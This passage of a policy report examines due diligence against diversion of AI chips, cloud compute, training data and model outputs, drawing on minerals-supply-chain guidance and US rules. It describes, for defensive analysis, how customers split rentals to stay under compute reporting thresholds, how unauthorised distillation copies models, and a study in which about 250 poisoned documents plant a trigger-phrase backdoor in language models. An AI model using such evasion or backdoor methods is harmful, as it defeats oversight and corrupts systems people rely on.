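By splitting its work among providers, a customer can evade any threshold that each provider applies separately. Suppose every provider must report a customer that uses 10²⁶ operations. A company that rents 10,000 chips from one provider for 290 days will reach that threshold. If it instead rents 2,500 chips from each of four providers for the same period, it does the same work, but each provider sees only a quarter of it and has nothing to report.

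The same trick gets around the November rule. BIS adds up capacity only across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work over a network as a single system, so it does not combine a customer's rentals at unconnected sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of five independent operators. Each operator would supply about 11 million units, just under the threshold, and the company would have about 55 million in total.

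Dividing a training run between distant sites slows it down, because chips that train one model must exchange results constantly, and they do this far more slowly between cities than within a building. Training methods that exchange results less often reduce the delay but do not eliminate it. However, a developer also needs chips for experiments, generating training data and serving users, and can run these jobs at separate sites with little loss. A company could therefore do its main training run at home and rent chips abroad for everything else.

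The obvious remedy is for each provider to report its large customers to BIS or another trusted body, which would add up the figures for each ultimate parent. If providers reported every customer with more than one million units, about 63 H200s, a company would need at least 13 providers to exceed 12 million units without being reported. A well-funded laboratory could find and manage 13 providers, though it would be inconvenient. It could also use 13 front companies with a single provider, so the totals would be reliable only if the ownership checks were.

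### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have good reasons to resist inspection of their work. A hospital may be training a model on patient records, and a developer's code may be its most valuable property. The objection is especially strong when the cloud provider also develops AI models, because its staff could learn a competitor's training methods.

Counting chip-hours is much less of a problem, because the provider does not need to read customers' files or code. The provider can still count the chips even if customers encrypt their data while the chips are processing it.

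Totals can also reveal secrets. If a rival learned that a developer's use had jumped from 2,000 chips to 20,000 in March, it could guess that a new model was on the way. The provider should keep daily records in-house, let auditors examine them on site and send only monthly totals to the shared tally. Staff who sell or develop AI models should have no access to the records or the tally.

Identity checks create a separate risk, because stored passports and ownership records would attract thieves. A student who rents one chip for a weekend should not have to supply them. A provider could run full ownership checks only on customers who rent more than, say, 50 chips, as long as it combines accounts that appear to belong to the same customer. Some countries may also forbid providers from sending customer records to an American agency. In that case, a local auditor could examine the records and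 report only whether a customer had crossed the threshold.

These precautions resolve most of the objections to measuring how much computing a customer uses, but not the objections to inspecting the work itself. A provider should inspect the work only with the customer's consent or a legal order.

### What usage logs leave unknown

Reliable logs can show how many chips an account used, when it used them and the most computing it could have obtained. An auditor can check the logs against the electricity bill. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, 1,000 busy chips use about 1,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If the logs show that most of the chips were idle but the bill is close to that figure, the operator has probably left a customer out of the logs. The bill would not reveal a customer's false name, because the same work uses the same amount of electricity whether a front company or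 anyone else runs it.

Logs are much less informative about purpose. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's load rises and falls over the day as people use it, so a provider can often tell the two apart. But some scientific simulations look like training, and some kinds of training look like a chatbot because they spend most of their time generating answers. A provider also can't tell from electricity use or network traffic whether a model is planning deliveries for a supermarket or for an army.

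Because recommender systems are exempt, a Chinese shopping company could rent 5,000 chips, run its recommendations on them during the day and train a language model on them at night. The provider's logs would show 5,000 chips in use by an exempt customer. A change in network traffic after midnight might raise suspicion, but the customer could say it was retraining its recommender, which shopping companies do regularly. To find out whether that was true, the provider would have to examine the customer's software or the finished model.

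## Applying the steps to training data

Due diligence on data has to start before training, because a finished model contains no list of its sources. A developer can follow the minerals guidance fairly closely for harms at the source, such as unlawful collection and the exploitation of annotators. The guidance helps much less with diversion, because data can be copied without the original going missing.

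### Harms at the source

A developer buying data is in much the same position as a refiner buying ore. Any harm happens before the purchase, the developer's money may support it, and the developer can threaten to withhold its next order. The OECD counts data providers, annotation firms and dataset curators as suppliers of AI inputs, which gives a buyer some basis for asking about their practices.

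In Step 1, the developer writes into its contracts what suppliers must disclose, and gives someone the power to reject a dataset even if the research team wants it. In Step 2, that person looks for red flags, such as a broker that can't name its sources or that offers a licence for uses the original publisher never allowed. A low price can also be a warning. For example, $5,000 for 100,000 labelled images is five cents an image. If careful labelling takes two minutes per image, an annotator could earn at most $1.50 an hour, even if the seller kept nothing.

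Step 3 can use the two response speeds in Annex II. If a supplier stole the data or used forced labour, the developer should immediately stop buying and using the data. If the annotators are badly paid, a six-month plan to raise their wages makes more sense, because they would lose the work if the buyer left.

An auditor can learn little about wages from a buyer's accounts. Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling work in Kenya, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama put their pay at up to $3.74 after tax and said that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. By either figure, an auditor who saw only OpenAI's invoices would have had no reason to worry. To learn what the workers earned, the auditor would have needed payslips and conversations with workers away from their managers.

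The trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD complained that the 2026 guidance for AI makes no concrete recommendations on labour rights violations, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. A developer that wants to set a minimum wage for annotators, or limit the hours they spend with graphic material, therefore has to choose the figure itself.

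Tampering is harder to find than low pay. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. An auditor who read 10,000 documents chosen at random from a collection of 100 million would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 1.2 million documents, which would take about ten years of full-time work at a minute each.

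Reading a random sample of the data works well for problems that affect a large share of it, such as missing licences, but is close to useless against tampering. To guard against tampering, the developer does better to restrict who can add material, record when each part arrived and test the trained model for odd behaviour. These measures may still miss a trigger phrase the developer has never seen.

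### What a developer's records can prove

A developer can keep six kinds of record for each dataset.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the developer says it obtained the data | Whether the supplier had the data lawfully |
| Licence | What the licensor permitted | Whether the licensor owned the rights |
| Consent | That people agreed to a stated use | Whether they understood it, or agreed to later uses |
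| Transformations | How the developer filtered, labelled or merged the data | Whether it left out a step |
| Recipients | Who received a copy from the developer | Who received one from them |
| Cryptographic fingerprints | That two files are identical | Whether an altered file came from the same source |

A cryptographic fingerprint is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Identical files produce the same string, while changing one letter produces a completely different one. If a developer fingerprints a dataset on arrival and again before training, it can show that nobody altered the files in between. If the developer also gives the fingerprint to an outside party, an auditor can compare it with the dataset presented at the audit and detect whether the developer has substituted a cleaner one.

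The fingerprint is the only record in the table that an auditor can verify by calculation. The rest are statements that an auditor has to check with someone else, such as the publisher that supposedly granted a licence. As with tagged ore, a broker can attach a genuine licence to the wrong files. A fingerprint taken afterwards would not reveal the mismatch, because it can only show whether the files have changed since it was taken.

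Many datasets lack even the basic statements. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. It found that on popular hosting sites, licence information was missing more than 70% of the time and error rates exceeded 50%. A developer that relied on those sites would often have found no licence to check, and could not have trusted the ones it did find. The audit is three years old and covered public datasets, so it doesn't show how well companies document the data they buy privately.

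Large developers disclose little about their training data. In December 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave the companies it examined an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the subjects they were most secretive about. The researchers had also changed their questions, so the drop is not an exact measure of declining openness. Some companies may keep excellent records without publishing them.

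The European Union's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main public datasets they used, state whether they licensed private ones, and describe how they collected material from websites. A large developer must list the top 10% of domain names it copied from, by amount of content. It must also describe how it used customers' data and how it respected publishers' refusals.

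The template could help a newspaper learn that a developer copied its site. It does not require a list of individual works, so a writer whose book is in a large private collection may learn nothing. It also does not require developers to say who else received the data, which an official concerned about diversion would want to know. The closest it comes is a section on synthetic data, where developers name the available models whose outputs they used for training. An auditor should not expect the summary to expose a company that harvested a rival's outputs without permission, because the company would have to admit it there.

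### The American rule on bulk personal data

One United States regime treats data somewhat like a controlled good. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* describes the programme as "effectively export controls" and lists AI development by foreign adversaries among its concerns. The rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025, and its due diligence and audit duties followed that October.

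The rule restricts transactions that would give six countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to sensitive data about Americans. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) explains that a company counts as a "covered person" if it is organised or mainly based in one of them, or if such companies own at least half of it. The rule still applies if names are removed from the data.

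For most data, the rule applies only above a threshold.

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 Americans |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as proteins or gene activity | More than 1,000 |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 |
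| Linked personal identifiers | More than 100,000 |
| Specified data about government sites and staff | Any amount |

A company has to add up its transactions with the same counterparty over the preceding 12 months, so ten sales of 15 genomes each exceed the threshold just as one sale of 150 would.

The rule bars companies from selling or licensing such data to a covered person, and from making any deal that gives a covered person access to bulk human genomic or similar data. It allows other employment, vendor and investment agreements, which it calls "restricted transactions", if they meet certain conditions. For example, a company might let a Chinese-owned contractor maintain a database of health records if the contractor could not read them.

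Companies that enter restricted transactions have to follow something close to the first four OECD steps. *Due diligence for restricted transactions*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a written policy that a responsible employee certifies each year. The company must verify and log the types and volumes of data, the identity and ownership of the parties, the end use of the data and the method of transfer. It must also meet federal security requirements designed to keep covered persons away from the data. An independent auditor examines all of this once a year.

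The audit appears more thorough than a smelter audit. The auditor must report which staff they interviewed, which systems they examined, and any instance in which the security measures failed. An auditor could comply by checking whether the contractor's account can open the health records, instead of just reading the policy that forbids it.

*The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Justice Department accepts internal auditors despite the rule's independence requirement, though it warns that they often lack the independence of outsiders. The department prescribes no auditing standard, so a company can reuse an audit it commissioned for another purpose if that audit covers the rule's requirements. The auditor gives the report to the company, which keeps it for ten years and provides it to the department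 on request.

The most serious limit for detecting diversion is that the audit duty applies only to companies that knowingly deal with covered persons under the permitted conditions, so it misses companies whose partners have deceived them. A broker that sells 5,000 genomes to a front company in Singapore, for example, may believe that it has no restricted transactions and therefore needs no audit.

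Brokers that sell to foreign companies outside the six countries have a lighter duty. They must prohibit the buyer by contract from passing the data on to a covered person, and report any violation they know of or suspect. The reporting duty is useful when a broker hears of a violation, but the rule doesn't require brokers to look for violations.

### Whether anyone enforces it

According to Charfoos and colleagues, companies should have completed their first annual audits by October 2026. Auditors have 60 days to write their reports, so companies whose audits ended on 6 October could still have been waiting for theirs in early December. It is too soon to say what the audits found, and the public may never learn because nobody has to publish them.

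The law allows a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

Accounts of enforcement differ. Anderson and colleagues called it "active" in August 2026 but named no case brought by the Justice Department. Five days later, Licata (2026) wrote in *Closing the Front Door* that the programme had "largely remained inert" since April 2025 and still needed to bring its first civil enforcement actions. Neither account is disinterested, since Anderson and colleagues are lawyers at a firm that advises companies on the rule, and Licata helped to run the programme and wants it to have more money. But the budget supports Licata's account, because the administration requested no funding for the programme for 2027, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million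 a year.

Private plaintiffs have been more active. Several have sued companies under an older law on intercepted communications, arguing that transfers forbidden by the data rule make the interception unlawful even where one party consented. In June 2026 a court in Illinois refused to dismiss one such case against the advertising company Index Exchange. Anderson and colleagues see these suits as a growing risk for companies. The suits could also reveal data flows that an auditor's private report would not, since a plaintiff whose case proceeds can demand internal documents.

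Licata recommends that the department begin with genomic data, where there are few companies to regulate and the national security case is clearest, and then move to data brokers. That order seems sensible for an agency with little money, but the brokers may be the more urgent problem if the aim is to stop sales that are already happening. In disclosures to the State of California for 2025, 33 data brokers reported selling data to, or sharing it with, governments or companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These annual disclosures do not establish that any particular sale broke the federal rule, but they show that officials can learn a lot by asking, at least from sellers that are not trying to hide.

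### Looking for a copy

An auditor who wants to find diverted data has four sorts of evidence, and each can fail when the others succeed.

Access logs record who opened or downloaded a dataset. They can reveal an employee who copied 50,000 records when the job required 50, or an account that was active after its owner had left. But once a customer has lawfully downloaded a full copy, the seller's logs don't record what the customer does with it. The seller has much more to examine if it keeps the data on its own servers and lets customers run their analyses there.

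An auditor can also test how a seller behaves. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as international buyers and approached American brokers that advertised data about military personnel. As Licata recounts, they bought records on nearly 30,000 service members and 5,000 friends and relatives for 12 to 32 cents each. At those prices, the whole purchase would have cost roughly $4,000 to $11,000. Even if a seller had a good screening policy on file, the test would have shown that the seller did not apply it. Test purchases are cheap and could be a routine part of Step 4, but they show only that a seller would supply a forbidden buyer, not whether it has already done so.

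A seller can apply the same idea to customers by including a right of inspection in its licence, then asking a customer at short notice to show where the data is stored and who has access. A refusal is informative, but a satisfactory answer proves only that the customer can control its own copy, and another copy may exist elsewhere.

### Marked records and statistical tests

Marked records help identify the source of a leak. The seller gives each customer a slightly different version of the dataset, for instance by adding a few invented entries unique to that customer. If a copy turns up with one customer's entries, the seller has strong evidence of where it came from.

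Having more marks helps when only part of the data turns up. With 20 marks spread at random, somebody who finds a tenth of the dataset has an 88% chance of finding at least one mark, but somebody who finds a hundredth has only an 18% chance. Using 200 marks would raise that 18% to 87%, but adding 200 imaginary patients would make the data less useful to a medical researcher. The seller can reduce the damage by varying something harmless, such as the codes that identify patients, although a recipient can strip those out more easily.

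If nobody finds the copy, the remaining evidence may be a model trained on it. Membership inference relies on the tendency of models to assign slightly higher probability to text they were trained on. An auditor measures the probability the model assigns to a record and compares it with the probability expected for similar records that were not in its training data.

These tests work poorly on single records. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried an unusually powerful version, which required training many comparison models. In realistic conditions, given one record the model had trained on and one it hadn't, the test correctly identified the training record less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor would rarely have the computing power or the knowledge of the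 company's training methods to do as well.

Evidence from many records can add up. If a test is right about each record 55% of the time, it should classify about 550 of 1,000 records correctly, compared with about 500 by guessing. If the records are independent, guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts. A fair comparison is hard to find, however. If the seller compares records from its 2024 dataset with new ones from 2026, the test may flag the older records because the model was trained on other documents from 2024, even if it was never trained on the dataset.

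Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this flaw undermines most accusations based on such tests, because the accuser cannot say how often the test would wrongly implicate an innocent developer. They recommend that the seller plant evidence in advance by generating, say, 1,000 random strings and inserting one, picked at random, in the dataset. A model that was not trained on the dataset would have only a one in 1,000 chance of assigning that string a higher probability than each of the other 999. Using several such strings makes the case very strong.

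The method is persuasive because the seller controls the comparison, but it has practical limits. The developer may have filtered out random strings before training, and the seller needs some access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. If a recipient uses its model privately, the seller can't test it. A negative result therefore doesn't show that the data stayed where it was.

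### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation makes the same problem worse, because the company willingly sold each of the outputs used to copy its model's abilities. Many customers have permission to distil, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distillation counts as diversion only when the customer lacks authorisation.

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said that three Chinese developers had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models to improve their own, and attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Only Anthropic can see the underlying records, and it competes with all three companies, so its figures need an outside check.

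OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025. When Nature reviewed the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model that year, DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's underlying model had trained on web pages, which contain plenty of text written by other companies' AI. That explanation is plausible, so it is weak evidence of deliberate distillation when a model imitates a rival's phrasing or even gives the rival's name as its own. Training on web pages would not explain millions of requests from accounts that a provider had traced to one company.

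There is good evidence that distillation can transfer real ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek, describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. The same starting model reached 47% when it was trained by trial and error, without R1's examples. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning, but American companies often hide their models' reasoning from customers, so a company that distils one of those models might gain less.

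Gudibande and colleagues (2023) were more sceptical in an earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models picked up its confident style but little of its factual knowledge. The two results are reasonably consistent, because an already capable model can learn a particular skill from examples of it, but a weak model cannot absorb a stronger model's general knowledge from a modest number of chats.

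The volume of requests is therefore a rough guide to the harm. Anthropic's total is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its experiment, but the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number used in the experiment. Those exchanges could still matter if they focused on something DeepSeek's models did badly, and might be almost worthless if they repeated what the models could already do.

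A provider can apply the same steps to distillation. Its terms forbid unauthorised training, its staff check large customers, and it closes accounts on reasonable suspicion. In Step 4, an auditor can compare a sample of closed accounts with a sample of large accounts that stayed open, to check whether staff treated similar cases alike. The auditor can establish how many answers each account received and whether they look more like training material than ordinary work. However, a company testing chatbots for sale, or a university studying them, may send similar requests. The auditor can't see what customers did with the answers, because the provider's auditor has no right to inspect customers' computers.

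Marking a model's outputs may help show whether another model was trained on them. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) gave a model's answers a faint statistical pattern, then trained a second model partly on those answers. With good access to the second model, they could detect the pattern with high confidence even when only 5% of its training text carried it. The provider has to mark its answers before anyone harvests them, and it needs access to the suspect model. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which makes that access easier to get.

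American law does not yet specify what providers must check. In October 2026, members of both parties proposed a bill to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on foreign distillation of American models (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards theft over innovation. The guidance would at least give auditors criteria for assessing providers' checks.

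### What the White House accord asks auditors to examine

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which train AI models or make the chips for them, promised in a September accord with President Trump to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors probably won't look at where training data came from or who was harvesting outputs, though it would be useful if they did.

The accord calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. The external auditor then assesses whether those controls work, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's statement of 3 December, which describes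 the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety". Neither account mentions training data, distillation or checks on customers.

An auditor could cover some of these subjects indirectly. An auditor assessing controls on biological risk might reasonably ask whether the developer trained the model on sensitive biological data. A company could also include customer checks in the contract, but the published commitments do not require it to. Nvidia's participation does not extend the promised audits to chips, because they concern models.

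Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls one year and judge them the next, which the OECD's rules for smelter auditors would forbid. Desai runs a business that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

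The companies aim to have a committee of independent directors review compliance by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no binding deadline. The pledges are voluntary and have no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If the companies want the audits to cover diversion, this is an easy time to say so because they are still writing the contracts.

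### One dataset, three laboratories

A hypothetical American company has collected the genomes and medical histories of 5,000 Americans. It licenses the dataset for commercial research to laboratories in Boston, Toronto and Singapore, and each downloads a full copy. A year later, a manager at the Singapore laboratory gives a copy to a company in Shenzhen that wants to train a model to predict disease.

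The dataset is far above the threshold of 100 genomes, so the American company could not have licensed it directly to the Shenzhen company. It could license the data to the Singapore laboratory if the contract forbade onward transfer to a covered person. The federal rule would not require the American company to conduct an annual audit, because none of its three licences is a restricted transaction. If the dataset had contained only viral genomes, the rule would not have applied, even though some people would consider such data more dangerous.

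| Step | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Management systems | Who holds a licensed copy, and what each laboratory promised | Any copy outside the register |
| 2. Risk identification | The Singapore laboratory's owners, funders and known Chinese partners | A manager who decides to share the data a year later |
| 3. Response | Whether the laboratory will answer questions and accept closer supervision | What an uncooperative laboratory has already sent |
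| 4. Independent audit | Weak security, missing logs, perhaps a recorded transfer | A copy that left no record at the laboratory |

Screening in Step 2 might have worked if the laboratory had belonged to the Shenzhen company. The laboratory was honest when it signed, and a check would have correctly identified its owners, but ownership turned out not to matter much. A second check at renewal could find a new partnership with the Shenzhen company if the laboratory had announced one.

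An auditor who visited one of the three laboratories each year would have a one in three chance of choosing the one in Singapore. If that laboratory's logs exposed the transfer half the time, the chance of detection would be about 17%. Visiting all three would raise it to 50%, at three times the cost. At every laboratory, including the one in Singapore, the auditor would find a complete dataset whose fingerprint matched the original.

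A leak is easier to detect if the American company prepared for it. Suppose it gave each laboratory different patient codes and ten invented patients. If somebody offered the whole dataset for sale, the company could identify Singapore as the source within minutes. If only a tenth of the records appeared, without their codes, there would still be a 65% chance that they included at least one invented patient. If the Shenzhen company published its model, the American company could test whether the model recognised these invented patients better than others it had never released.

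All of that depends on the American company being able to see the copy or the model. If a Shenzhen company used the model only for its own research, the American company would have nothing to examine, and the most likely source of the truth would be an employee in Singapore or Shenzhen who chose to talk.

Once it had good reason to suspect the leak, the American company would have to report it to the Justice Department. It could end the Singapore licence and demand that both companies delete their copies, but it could not confirm that either had done so. It could have avoided much of this by keeping the genomes on its own servers and letting the laboratories run their analyses there. The manager in Singapore could then have passed on some results, but not the 5,000 genomes. Researchers would have found this arrangement slower and more restrictive.

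## Reporting to the public and to authorities

The company in the genome example would have to report its leak to the Justice Department, but not to the public. Step 5 of the minerals guidance emphasizes public reporting instead. Companies publish an account of their due diligence once a year, and the OECD relies largely on readers to act on it.

### What companies publish and what they may withhold

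OECD (2016) asks for the most disclosure from upstream firms, which handle the mineral between the mine and the smelter. They should describe their policy, say who is directly responsible for it, and explain their controls over minerals and what those controls revealed. They should also publish their risk assessment, the steps they took in response, and their payments to governments. Smelters should do all this and publish their audit reports. Downstream firms, which buy the refined metal or products that contain it, should mainly explain how they identified the smelters in their supply chain and assessed those smelters' due diligence.

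Companies may withhold information on grounds of business confidentiality, which the OECD defines as prices and supplier relationships. A smelter can therefore report that it assessed all its suppliers without naming any of them, but anyone who wants to trace a metal needs to know who supplied it. The OECD partly makes up for this by asking companies to disclose everything to any official body with a mandate to collect such information, once one exists.

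The stated aim of Step 5 is to "generate public confidence" in what companies are doing. *Responsible Gold Guidance V9*, from the LBMA, the trade body for London's gold market, gives refiners much the same aim. The aim is odd because a report can raise confidence without helping readers notice a failure.

Many companies publish very little. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Digging for disclosure* summarises a review of about 75 Chinese smelters and refiners, of which 76% published no due diligence report and 73% published no audit summary. Only four published a policy, an annual report and an audit summary, and two of those were foreign-owned. The published reports were generic.

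### Testing the mechanism on American filings

A public report stops a payment to an armed group only if somebody acts on it. For example, a campaigner might read that a smelter buys from a dangerous area and ask a phone manufacturer about it. The manufacturer, worried about its customers and investors, could then press the smelter until it drops the supplier. This won't happen if the report is too vague or if nobody with influence over the smelter cares.

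The United States has tested this kind of reporting on a large scale. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, listed companies have reported on their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold since 2014. A company first asks its suppliers where the minerals came from. If the minerals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company investigates their source and files a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of the law's sponsors hoped consumers and investors would use the filings to make better-informed decisions.

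Congress had the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes, study the results regularly. The last of these studies, GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), uses a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023, so its percentages could be off by up to ten points. About 94% of companies carried out due diligence, nearly all using the OECD's five steps. Of these, 62% could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. GAO (2016) put the figure at 67% for the 2015 filings, so eight years of practice made little measurable difference.

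Only 15% of the companies in the sample could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, up from about 3% in 2015, and all of those companies said no. Researchers who visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35% of the small tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and 55% of the small gold mines. Some of that metal probably reached American companies, but no company in the sample reported it.

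This may have causes other than dishonesty. Companies get most of their information by surveying their suppliers, and 43% of the companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Smelters regard the countries they buy from as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes give buyers one combined list of countries for all the smelters they cover. A buyer cannot tell from that list where its own metal came from.

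The law also gives companies a reason to stay vague. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the government could not make companies declare that their products had "not been found" to be conflict-free, because this violated their free speech rights. SEC staff then advised that a company needed an independent audit only if it chose to call its products conflict-free. None of the companies in the sample made that claim, and seven of all 1,017 filers submitted an audit.

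The filings have still had some effect. Industry representatives told GAO that companies keep reporting partly because they fear losing business, and one company said it had removed every smelter that did not conform to the main audit standard. Such pressure can work when a large buyer knows which smelter to press, but it doesn't show whether the smelter's suppliers are lying.

### Whether the rule reduced violence

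GAO found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and concluded that it had probably made no difference in neighbouring countries. GAO compared the Congolese territories likely to be most affected by the law with less affected ones between July 2004 and December 2022, controlling for mineral prices, rainfall, earlier violence and nearby fighting.

Violence also spread around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with such mines, the chance of a violent event in any month rose by 43% to 95% compared with the six years before the law. Armed groups may have moved to gold because it is easier to carry and harder to trace, and because most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule does not cover.

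The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results. The "affected" territories included those where Congo's president banned mining for six months from September 2010, soon after Congress passed the law, so the ban may have caused some of the disruption. GAO also cites a 2024 study of the period after filings began, in which Bok Baik and colleagues found that conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely around gold mines.

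That pattern suggests that reporting can push armed groups away from the minerals that buyers watch, but it is much weaker evidence that reporting makes anyone safer. Experts told GAO they would not have expected a disclosure rule alone to improve safety, since armed groups also get money from roadblocks, timber, kidnapping and taxes on crops.

### Where the disclosure rules stand

The American rule is still in force, but the SEC hardly enforces it. Companies had to file by 1 June 2026. In 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skip the due diligence and the full report, and according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026*, they have not withdrawn that statement. It does not bind the commissioners, who could still bring a case.

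Some members of Congress want to go further and repeal the requirements. A House committee sent a repeal bill to the full chamber in March 2026, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as awaiting a vote. In a letter of 2 June, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the requirements. They cited a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, and argued that the rule drives American firms out of Central Africa and leaves its minerals to China. The cost is a fair objection to filings that contain so little. But the two chairmen treat the lack of content as a reason to abolish the filings, when they contain so little partly because the SEC decided to let companies leave things out.

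The European Union's 2017 minerals regulation still requires importers to report publicly each year. On 24 February 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to simpler rules on sustainability reporting and due diligence, but those rules amend other laws and appear not to change the minerals regulation.

### Why publicity works less well against diversion

A phone buyer may be upset to learn that the purchase helped fund a militia. But a data centre operator wants its servers soon and at a good price, and loses nothing if some of the seller's other servers end up in Shenzhen. It may even prefer a lax seller, which asks fewer questions. Investors have mixed motives too, because diverted sales bring in revenue until somebody discovers them. They should worry about fines and lost export licences, but how much they worry depends on how likely they think BIS is to act.

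Journalists and legislators are more likely than customers to act on a seller's due diligence report. Both have already looked into where Nvidia's chips go, and they can put pressure on a seller even if its customers don't care.

Diverters can also read the reports. If a seller announces that it inspects every site with at least 100 servers, a diverter will order 99 for each of several sites. If the seller never visits the same site twice in a year, a list of the sites inspected so far also helps diverters, because an operator listed in March knows it won't be inspected again until January. The November rule's threshold for remote access is public because companies have to know the law, so sellers should set their own inspection triggers lower and keep them private.

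### Dividing the information by reader

In European law, *Article 7 Disclosure obligations* requires mineral importers to give their audit reports to national authorities, pass supply chain information to their immediate buyers and publish an annual report for the public. A chip seller could divide its reporting in a similar way, although it needs to get information from its buyers more than it needs to give them any.

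| Reader | When | What the seller reports |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Every year | Totals sold, verified, missing and refused; sales by country; the auditor's name and general methods |
| BIS, in confidence | Every quarter | Serial numbers, sites, end users and their owners, full audit reports, rules for choosing sites |
| BIS enforcement staff | Within two working days | Any reasonable suspicion of diversion, with serial numbers, last confirmed location and shipping details |

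The two-day limit is a suggestion, but any limit has to be short. The first shipments in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China within a few weeks, so a report at the end of the quarter would have come too late to stop them.

The seller should not tell the customer about an urgent notice, since a guilty customer would move the servers. It also should not publish the customer's name, because many suspicions will turn out to be wrong. BIS can warn other sellers if the evidence justifies it, which would make it harder for a refused buyer to order the same goods elsewhere. Sellers that circulated their own blacklist would risk ruining an honest company that had no way to reply.

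### A one-page public report

The server builder and all the figures below are invented.

*Illustration: annual diversion report of a server builder, 2026*

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Controlled AI servers delivered | 10,000, containing 80,000 chips, to 160 sites |
| Verified in place by year end | 7,000 (70%) |
| Method of verification | Auditor tested 600 on site; 6,400 answered an automatic location check |
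| Supported only by customers' documents | 2,200 (22%) |
| No successful check | 800 (8%) |
| Auditor's visits | 30 sites, unannounced; auditor chose sites and servers at random |
| Quality of the auditor's test | Recognised 17 of 20 replicas in blind trials |
| Discrepancies | 85 servers: 34 away for repair, 27 moved without consent and since found, 24 still missing |
| Unresolved cases | 3, covering the 24 missing servers; all reported to BIS; oldest open for 140 days |
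| Orders paused | 46: 33 later shipped, 9 refused, 4 undecided |
| Shipments refused | 410 servers, in the 9 refused orders |
| Auditor's appointment | Assigned by the regulator, paid a fixed fee from an industry fund |

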